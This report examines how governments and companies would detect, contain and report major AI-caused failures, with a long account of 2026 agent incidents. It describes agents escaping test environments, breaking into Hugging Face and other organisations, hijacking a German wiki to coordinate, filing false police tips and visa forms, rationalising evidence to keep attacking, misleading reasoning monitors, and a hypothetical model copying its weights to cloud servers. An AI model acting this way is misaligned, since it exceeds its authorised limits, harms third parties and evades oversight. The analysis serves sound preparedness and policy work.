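# How well institutions could respond to a large failure caused by AI

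## What would institutions have to do if an AI system caused a major failure?

AI emergency preparedness is planning for sudden, serious harm from artificial intelligence. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) gave an early definition: a government's ability to detect and prepare for urgent national security threats that involve AI. The paper borrowed from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where planners don't know what form the next emergency will take or when it will come. Governments have since taken up the idea. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) notes that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for government and industry to include AI in their incident-response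 doctrine.

A few institutions would handle most of the response. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests advanced models and helps write technical standards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps federal agencies and the operators of essential services resist cyberattacks and recover from them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, hold the models and most of the records of what those models do.

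American documents from late 2026 may use "Super Intelligence" to mean AI. President Trump is campaigning to rename AI this way (Hendrix 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*), and CAISI's official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### What counts as a large AI-caused failure

A large AI-caused failure is an event in which an AI system's behaviour is a main cause of harm on a national scale or worse. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, in line with the top tier of China's natural disaster plan and the "catastrophic risk" of California's frontier AI law. Above that threshold, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) grades severity as national, globally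 catastrophic or existential.

The words "main cause" exclude an ordinary cyberattack on an AI system. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) divides incidents by whether the AI is the object or the subject. The AI is the object in a cybersecurity incident, such as when someone steals a model or poisons its training data, and the subject when its use or malfunction causes the harm.

Raunak and Cihon include both misuse and malfunction in that last category, so it covers more than failures of the AI itself. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to polish a letter has misused AI but is still the main cause of the loss. An attack counts as an AI-caused failure only if the AI did work that the attackers could not have done on their own, or could not have done at that scale. The distinction is blurry, and officials will not have time to argue about it during a crisis.

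Slow harms such as job losses fall outside the definition because they have no moment when the emergency begins. Mengesha and colleagues preferred scenarios with a clear trigger because it marks the onset of the crisis and the points where a government can step in. The distinction affects planning in the UK, where the national risk register lists AI as a chronic risk. They argue that this leaves only one working route in British government for planning against an acute AI emergency.

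### Four kinds of failure

The first kind involves an AI agent, a system that takes actions with software tools to pursue a goal. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. The agent might move machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without permission. An agent that obeys a malicious command hidden in a web page does not qualify, because it is following the attacker's instruction. A near-miss stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agent incidents of 2026 at frontier developers were control incidents, though far below national scale. The same behaviour could cause damage on a national scale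 if the agent had access to a power grid or a payment system.

Even without a rogue agent, a single defect can strike thousands of organisations on the same day, because they may all rely on one model. Raunak and Cihon list malfunctions that could do this, including hallucination (false output presented as fact) and operational failure in critical infrastructure. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues warn that critical failures of advanced models could widely disrupt essential services and infrastructure networks, and might worsen existing weaknesses in other areas. Withdrawing the model to contain the failure also causes harm, because it stops every service that depends on it. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that responders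 who cannot see how far an incident extends may suspend much more than they need to.

In an AI-enabled attack, people cause harm intentionally and use AI for speed or expertise. Such cyberattacks are already routine. Greig (2026) reported in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that by November 2026 CISA had responded to many intrusions in which attackers used AI agents to automate stages of the work, though it would not say how many. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Wasil and colleagues imagined a biological attack in which users bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop a weapon. Health agencies and cyber teams at least have systems for responding to outbreaks and intrusions, whatever tool the attacker used.

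Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is very costly or impossible. The taxonomy in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) first separates cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible". When it is impossible, the outcome depends on investment made beforehand to reduce what an AI system could attack. In one path to loss of control sketched by Wasil and colleagues, a developer under competitive pressure hands much of its AI research to a new model, whose abilities grow faster than the staff's understanding of it. Evaluators come to fear that the model could break out of the research network and copy itself to a remote data centre, and they cannot reliably tell whether it is deceiving them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*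 proposes seven warning signs, including scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing goals while appearing to behave well.

### How AI failures differ from floods and pandemics

Emergency law and emergency services grew up around natural disasters and disease, and much of that experience carries over. Some of it does not.

The plainest difference between an AI failure and a flood or epidemic is speed. A flood moves down a river past gauges, and an epidemic needs days or weeks to pass from person to person, but software can act and copy itself in minutes. Reporting deadlines are set in hours or days. Zhang and colleagues cite a limit of 24 hours in California where death or serious injury is imminent, and two days in the EU's code of practice for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

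Public agencies run the river gauges and many of the disease laboratories, whereas private companies own the AI models, the activity logs and most of the computers the models run on. When Mengesha and colleagues rated what governments would need to do in a range of AI crises, the actions involving this private infrastructure tended to be the hardest to improvise.

Unlike a flood, a software failure can go unexplained for hours. On 13 November 2026 a telecommunications failure halted all flights in the United States. When a reporter asked whether AI might be to blame, the Secretary of Homeland Security, Markwayne Mullin, answered that "you just cannot rule out anything at this point", according to Hendrix. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration later cleared its new AI system, SMART, and that officials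 pointed to ageing equipment. *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the stop lasted about five hours and that sources traced it to an update of the network behind air traffic control. AI was not involved, but Mullin could not say so while the planes were grounded, even though aviation is one of the most closely supervised industries in the country.

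An AI failure could be harder to contain than a pandemic, which travels with people, so a state can respond by closing airports. A model may belong to a company in one country, run in a data centre in another and do damage in a third. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are even harder to contain because no government or company can recall them.

### The stages of a response

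A full response has seven stages: detect the failure, identify its cause, decide who leads the response, contain the failure, inform the public, repair the damage and learn from what happened. Official schemes divide the process differently. NIST, NSA and CISA give developers five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover, report). Chinese law has four, which Zhang and colleagues translate as prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. China's cybersecurity standards committee applied these four stages to generative AI services in its September 2025 guidelines.

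The stages of a response overlap in practice. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a developer notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, that the agency coordinate emergency containment, and that the investigation of the cause come afterwards. Containing the incident first is sensible when every hour adds damage, but it still requires a working guess about the cause, because shutting down the wrong system wastes time and may cut off people who depend on it. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

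### One case, from detection to repair

Mengesha and colleagues consider a test case in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself to rented cloud computers. They argue that imagining this one event is enough to work out who would have to detect it, which agency would be responsible for handling it, whom that agency should consult and what powers would stop it. They leave the answers open, but institutions' existing duties suggest some.

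The developer would probably notice first, if anyone did. A model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, form a very large file, and moving it leaves traces on a network. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored. If the developer's monitors missed the transfer, the cloud company would have the next chance to notice, but it would see little more than a new customer renting a lot of processors. After that, discovery would depend on a victim, such as a firm whose systems the copy had broken into. Members of the public couldn't report odd behavior, because they wouldn't be using an unreleased model. Government would most likely hear about the copy from one of these companies.

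Investigators would then have to establish whether the model copied itself out of the company or somebody, such as a foreign intelligence service, stole it. The two could look much alike in the first hours, since both could involve a large transfer to an unfamiliar destination using valid passwords. Police and counter-intelligence would handle a theft. If the model acted without instruction, responders would need people who understand that model, and they would have to ask whether other copies of it inside the company are still safe to run.

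No American agency is clearly responsible for responding to a major AI failure. Based on their functions, CISA should lead, since it already handles intrusions, and CAISI should be its technical adviser. Yet Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that CISA was missing from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force, and experts warned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. Wasil and colleagues had called for a clearer division of responsibility in 2024. In Britain, Mengesha and colleagues could not find anyone named as responsible even for planning across departments. In the EU, the AI Office supervises the developer, but emergency services answer to national governments.

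Whoever led the response would have to ask the developer what the model can do and how to recognise it, and ask the cloud company which machines it is on and who else is using them. The NSA and any government with an affected data centre on its territory would also need to know.

To stop the model, authorities would order the cloud company to disconnect the machines from the network, preserve their contents as evidence, and then shut them down. In parallel, they would order the developer to stop running the model and cancel every password and key it could have read. Many cloud companies would probably comply after a telephone call, but legal compulsion would matter if a company asked for proof, refused or was based abroad. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes a 2025 conclusion by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, that the British government lacks "the necessary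 powers to intervene in a crisis". The shutdown would also have to reach every copy of the model. Somani and colleagues caution that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

Officials would have to make a public statement while much of this was still unknown. They would need to warn organisations at risk of attack by the copy, without causing a rush to disconnect safe systems. They would also have to assume that a model with internet access could read the announcement.

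Repairing the damage would mean wiping the rented machines, replacing stolen credentials and rebuilding any system the model had entered. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume work. Learning from the failure would require access to the developer's records, so *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes giving the agency legal authority to obtain what it needs to find the cause.

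### Capability and capacity

A response capability is something an institution must be able to do in a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues write each one as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "compute". Institutional capacity is the extent to which the institution has the people, knowledge, money, legal powers and public consent to do it. For example, ordering a cloud company to stop a computation is a response capability. An institution's capacity to do this depends on whether an official with the power to sign the order can be reached in the middle of the night, whether an engineer can identify the machines it should cover, and whether the public will accept losing whatever else was running on them.

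The two are easy to confuse, because a law or a plan can create a capability on paper. For example, Mengesha and colleagues observe that rules requiring developers to report incidents assume that someone receiving the reports can work out the cause, contain the problem and repair the damage. The slides for the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that serves the US intelligence agencies, state that few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures.

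Gaps in government capabilities would do the most harm in a loss-of-control crisis. In a pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list against a set of crisis scenarios. They judged that a government could improvise only one of the 13 in time. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a single missing capability would defeat the response. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, at most twice for each capability, and treat the numbers as illustrations. Their reasoning is stronger than their figures. In the case of the self-copying model, for example, a well-drafted shutdown order is useless if nobody has noticed the transfer or knows which machines to name in the order. They also assumed a generic, competent government, and left a separate audit of actual governments' capacity for later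 work.

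## How did institutions respond to the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents run by two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, repeatedly acted on real computer systems that their tasks should never have involved. Most of the known incidents happened during evaluations, in which testers gave a model hard tasks to measure its abilities, often with some of its safeguards switched off. The damage was small, but companies, victims and governments had to carry out the early stages of a real response.

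### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into part of the computer network that runs Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking skills that included tasks no OpenAI model had solved. They got out of their test environment, searched online for answers and concluded that Hugging Face might have them. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity.

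Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its monitoring system, which uses language models to separate real warnings from noise, flagged it within days. Staff closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and told the police. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack, but the company did not know whose model it was.

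At first, OpenAI did not know that it was involved either. OpenAI's technical report on the breach says that the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached any OpenAI data. Two days later, an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's own network started an investigation that at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, so each company had part of the evidence. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

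In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is accurate for OpenAI's own network, but the victim had publicly disclosed the break-in five days earlier.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the same hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day agents were back on the internet. The leaders who handled the outage had not realised that the agents were organising through a message board, although colleagues had seen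 signs of it in May. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its monitoring worked at least some of the time, but the company lacked a reliable way to get strange observations to someone with the authority and context to act on them.

OpenAI took longer to contain its own model than one might expect. It began stopping the test runs on 19 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of models. It then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

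Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers with the leading commercial AI models. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one, so they blocked the requests. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours. Hugging Face says this work would usually take days.

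Alex Stamos, of the software security company Corridor, made a related complaint in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), arguing that White House restrictions had made models harder to use for defence. In June the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic restored the model two weeks later with a new safeguard that also rejects some harmless requests. Hugging Face added that its experience is not an argument against safeguards. That experience does suggest that responders need to arrange access to a capable model before an emergency. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access after the breach.

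### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own test records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By 24 July, in a set of 141,006 test runs, staff had identified three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic sent notice to the three organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

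A misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company, Irregular, had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told that they were offline. In the case Anthropic considered most harmful, a model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Another model published harmful code in a public software library. The code stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

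On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January, that its first review had missed. Staff came across the overlooked records in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

The company also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task, and that it had relied too heavily on their written reasoning. It attributed both the missed records and the hasty diagnosis partly to its wish to disclose quickly. Fast reporting is probably still worthwhile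 despite such errors, because an organisation with an intruder in its systems needs to know within days. But an authority receiving such a report should treat the number of victims and the stated cause as provisional.

Nobody noticed the incidents for months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company's monitoring had neglected evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of records afterwards. It has since added monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and these reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic tested them against the incidents. A second type of monitor, which checks a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the case of the harmful code because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation misled the monitor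 too.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI, disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unauthorised action on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the behaviour as sustained and directed at real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Once staff detected the activity, they quickly declared an incident and ended the tests.

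### The German wiki

Both companies had chosen to publish what they found in July, but other people revealed the next case. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a small German-language site for programmers, and used it to swap information about their tasks. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) reports that they made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits over three months, even though a moderator kept trying to remove them. The moderator could see that something was wrong, but a flood of strange posts is not enough to trace the problem to an AI company.

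The Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group searching the web for disobedient AI programs, found the posts in late August. Reuters published the story on 4 September. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story appeared.

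The claim about what OpenAI knew rests on unnamed sources, although Nolan considered the circumstantial evidence strong. If the claim is right, OpenAI probably knew about the wiki when it published its long and otherwise candid account of the Hugging Face breach on 26 August. A company can be open about an incident that the victim has already made public while withholding one that nobody else has traced to it.

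More cases followed within days. Nolan (2026) reported on 9 September, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, that the agents had spread well beyond the wiki. The same month, OpenAI apologised for an agent that had hacked an Australian health data portal. CP24's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026), a Reuters report, calls the hack the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website.

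### Visa applications and a false murder tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes further cases, in which models submitted sensitive forms on real websites or got around restrictions to reach data that normally required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic named none of them, partly at their request, and judged that the effects were minimal.

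Two of the agencies disclosed their cases themselves. A State Department official said that a model under test had submitted one visa application in May and 19 more in August (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The department processed none of them. Anthropic discovered the government cases in late September and told the State Department on 8 October.

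The other agency was the Philadelphia police. On 18 July a Claude model used a police website to submit a tip about an unsolved murder, falsely claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit filling in forms. According to CP24, the police said the tip was "flagged as spam" and never reached investigators. Anthropic notified them in the week of 5 October, more than eleven weeks after the tip, and they called the "two-month delay" unacceptable.

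The agency does not appear to have known in either case that a machine had written to it. Spam filters and routine checks stopped the submissions from doing harm but gave no one a reason to ask where they had come from.

### How long each discovery took

The last column of the table runs from the first known event to the first public report.

| Incident | First event | Developer noticed | Those affected knew | Public knew | Total delay |
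|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 19 July | By 16 July, from their own monitoring | 16 July | 5 days |
| First three intrusions (Anthropic) | April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Fourth intrusion (Anthropic) | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | 7 to 8 months |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring | Reportedly weeks before 4 September | Moderator saw the edits as they appeared | 4 September | About 3 months or more |
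| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 4 to 5 months |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | Late September | Week of 5 October | 9 October | 12 weeks |

The victim with the shortest delay was the only one with strong monitoring of its own, and it is also a technology company that specialises in AI. In Anthropic's cases, nearly all of the delay was the time the company took to notice the incidents. It sent notice within three days of learning about the first three intrusions. It took more than a week to tell the State Department about the visa forms, perhaps because it thought them less serious.

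No public authority was the first to notice any of the incidents in the table. AISI caught its agents because it was running the test. The figures probably overstate how well the institutions did, because they cover only the incidents that somebody eventually found.

News of one incident also helped to uncover others. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had announced an incident, and it found the fourth intrusion because it was preparing records for an outside investigator. Without OpenAI's announcement, the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models had entered might have remained unaware of the intrusions for much longer.

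### The response in Washington

Before the autumn, the Trump administration had relied on voluntary frameworks and on companies regulating themselves. Members of Congress called for testimony. In September the President issued an executive order and reached what officials describe as a memorandum of understanding with the country's leading AI developers. The administration also set up a White House task force on AI, called the Super Intelligence Force. By the end of the month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had opened an inquiry into AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a headline carried by CP24.

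The Force's three co-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon. None of them comes from CISA or CAISI. Jay Clayton, who is both the White House's AI "czar" and Director of National Intelligence, joined them in dealing with Anthropic.

Anthropic's October disclosure was an early test of the Force. The Force's leaders issued a statement, printed in full by Curi and colleagues, that notifying the government and repairing the damage was "not optional" for any AI company. They said developers must report incidents immediately, cooperate with federal and state police, and prevent a repeat. They also told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and the affected organisations.

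The statement specified no deadline in hours or days and no penalty for failing to report. It called the duty a national security obligation and mentioned the memorandum of understanding, but cited no statute. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with the government would comply anyway, but it is much less clear what officials could do about one that didn't comply.

The government also depended on Anthropic to learn what had happened. The Force learned the details on 9 October, when the company contacted it. Anthropic had told the State Department on the Thursday and the Philadelphia police sometime the same week. The company was therefore contacting victims one by one, in an order it chose, when a single federal contact point could have passed on the warning. The delay hardly mattered because the incident involved only a handful of harmless forms. If the same agents had been damaging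 the agencies' systems, the agencies contacted last would have suffered more damage before they were warned.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the cases were. The Force called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems, while Anthropic considered them much less severe than the intrusions it had reported in July and September. Anthropic has the better case on harm, since nobody acted on the tip and no visa was issued because of the forms. The police and the Force have the better case on notification. A false statement to murder investigators could have wasted their time or pointed them towards an innocent person, and the police were best placed to judge that risk. The federal definition of a control incident covers only "significant" actions, so a developer applying it on its own can decide that a case like this one doesn't qualify.

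Existing criminal law was little help. CP24 points out that Pennsylvania makes it an offence to knowingly give the police false information, but the law refers to "a person", which may not include an AI agent.

### The response in Brussels

The European Union already had a law covering the companies' models, the AI Act, and its inquiries have been more formal. OpenAI had submitted an incident report on the German wiki by 7 September, three days after the Reuters story, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026). By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month.

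If the investigations begin in December, they will start about five months after the Hugging Face breach. That is not slow for a regulator building a case that may end in a fine. Such a case is meant to establish responsibility and change what companies do next, and it could not have helped Hugging Face in July. The inquiries also might not get far. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers models under test, which would put most of the 2026 incidents outside the Commission's reach.

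### How demanding a test it was

The agents in these incidents were fairly easy to deal with. They accessed other people's systems only to finish the tasks they had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide their actions. Both companies could reconstruct events because they had detailed records of their agents' actions and written reasoning. Investigators would have had much less evidence if an agent had hidden its actions or moved to machines that its developer did not control.

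The outcome also depended partly on luck. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that one model had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers later re-ran the episode from various points, the model continued the attack in most runs.

The companies also cooperated. OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine how its models had behaved. Anthropic gave METR wide access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks. Both companies had reason to help because their reputations were at stake and regulators were watching. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of what would happen with a developer that denied responsibility, had gone bankrupt or was based in an unfriendly country.

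Institutions also did not have to cope with large-scale harm. No hospital lost a system it relied on, and no government had to calm a frightened public or choose which services to restore first. The evidence from 2026 covers only the first stages of a response, and it is discouraging. The break-in at Hugging Face had ended six days before OpenAI's alert, and Anthropic's test runs had ended weeks or months before anyone understood what the models had done. With delays like these, containment would come too late to help in a fast-moving failure.

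Some responders stopped agents that were still active. Hugging Face shut them out of its systems, OpenAI later halted them on its own network, and AISI ended its tests. All three controlled the machines they had to switch off or disconnect, and nobody in 2026 had to stop an agent running on machines that someone else controlled.

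## Would the authorities find out in time?

A government usually learns of an AI failure only after someone else notices it and decides to report it. The total delay has three parts: the detection delay, from the event until someone notices it; the reporting delay, from then until the authorities hear about it; and the response delay, from the report until someone acts on it. Hoefer (2026) draws a similar distinction in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, based on the false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police.

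A legal deadline for reporting a problem shortens only the delay between discovering it and reporting it. Anthropic took more than two months to notice the tip, and the police heard within about two weeks after that. A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery could have shortened only the delay after Anthropic noticed the tip.

A deadline might even slow detection. California's time limits start when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its records has nothing to report. No law required Anthropic to search, and a more cautious company might have chosen not to, to avoid learning of an incident.

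Nobody knows how many incidents are still undiscovered. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer of 2026. This is a guess, though by people who know the monitoring systems well. If it is roughly right, stricter deadlines would have revealed only a small share of the incidents.

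### What the laws require

| Jurisdiction | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53, in force) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
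| European Union (AI Act) | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| United Kingdom | No AI-specific duty | – | – | – |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and sets a 72-hour limit, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

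These deadlines are long compared with how quickly software can act. An agent that broke into a new organisation every ten minutes would reach 144 organisations in 24 hours, 432 in 72 hours and 2,160 in 15 days. A responsible company would call for help long before the deadline, so the deadlines matter most for companies that are slow or reluctant to do so.

American fines are unlikely to worry a company that is reluctant to report a failure. The payments news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the maximum fine for a first violation in New York is $1 million. That is 0.2% of the revenue at which the law starts to apply. In Europe, a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million.

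### Incidents that fall below the threshold

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

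Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the 2026 escapes clearly met this standard. The think tank GovAI notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet it. So a frontier developer's agents could break into another company without triggering the best-known American reporting law.

European law is a little broader but less clear. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think the Hugging Face breach arguably falls outside all of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI reported the breach anyway,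 and the EU AI Office judged the report insufficient.

The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, is more specific. It allows two days for an initial report on serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It explicitly counts a model copying its own weights out of the company as a cybersecurity breach.

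The difference would matter if an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers. A company that had signed the code would have five days to tell the AI Office. In California the company might not have to report this until somebody was hurt, unless the model had deceived its developer to escape. A five-day deadline is better than no duty to report, but five days is too long to wait in such a case.

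The code also divides reporting into stages. After the initial report, the company sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Staged reporting makes it easier for a company to report an incident before it understands the cause. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation.

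### Who has no duty to report

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, lists California, New York and the EU, but not Britain, as the jurisdictions that require AI incident reports. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience warned that the British science ministry had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents, and urged it to stop relying on the news to learn about new harms. Data protection law fills part of the gap, because organisations must usually report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours. But that duty falls on the victim, and most of Anthropic's victims did not know that a model had broken in.

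No federal law in the United States clearly requires a company to report that its agents have escaped. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would introduce incident reporting and override some state laws, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The authorities could also learn of an escape from its victims. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, but it needs a detailed rule to take effect. In late September, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the rule was expected soon but that important details were still uncertain.

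Laws aimed at frontier developers also don't cover others who run capable agents. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider this experiment more worrying than the Hugging Face breach. If someone released such a worm, the developer of the underlying model might have no record of it, and whoever released it would be unlikely to report it. Matias and Zhang therefore argue for independent reporting on open models and agents.

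Members of the public could supply some of these reports. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also describes systems that take information from users and victims as well as companies. A public reporting office could have compared a complaint from the German wiki's moderator with others like it. It would also receive many complaints about ordinary spam and need staff who could tell the difference.

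### The federal guidance

On 16 October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The guidance covers far more than the state laws do. An agent that gets past a restriction inside its developer's own network can count as a control incident, even if the restriction is implicit and there is no injury or outside victim.

The NSA's press release (2026) described control incidents more narrowly, as significant actions "with real-world impacts". A company that relied on the release could leave out an escape its staff had contained internally. Two companies could also grade the same event differently, because the guidance tells each developer to set its own severity criteria and leaves a common scoring system for future work.

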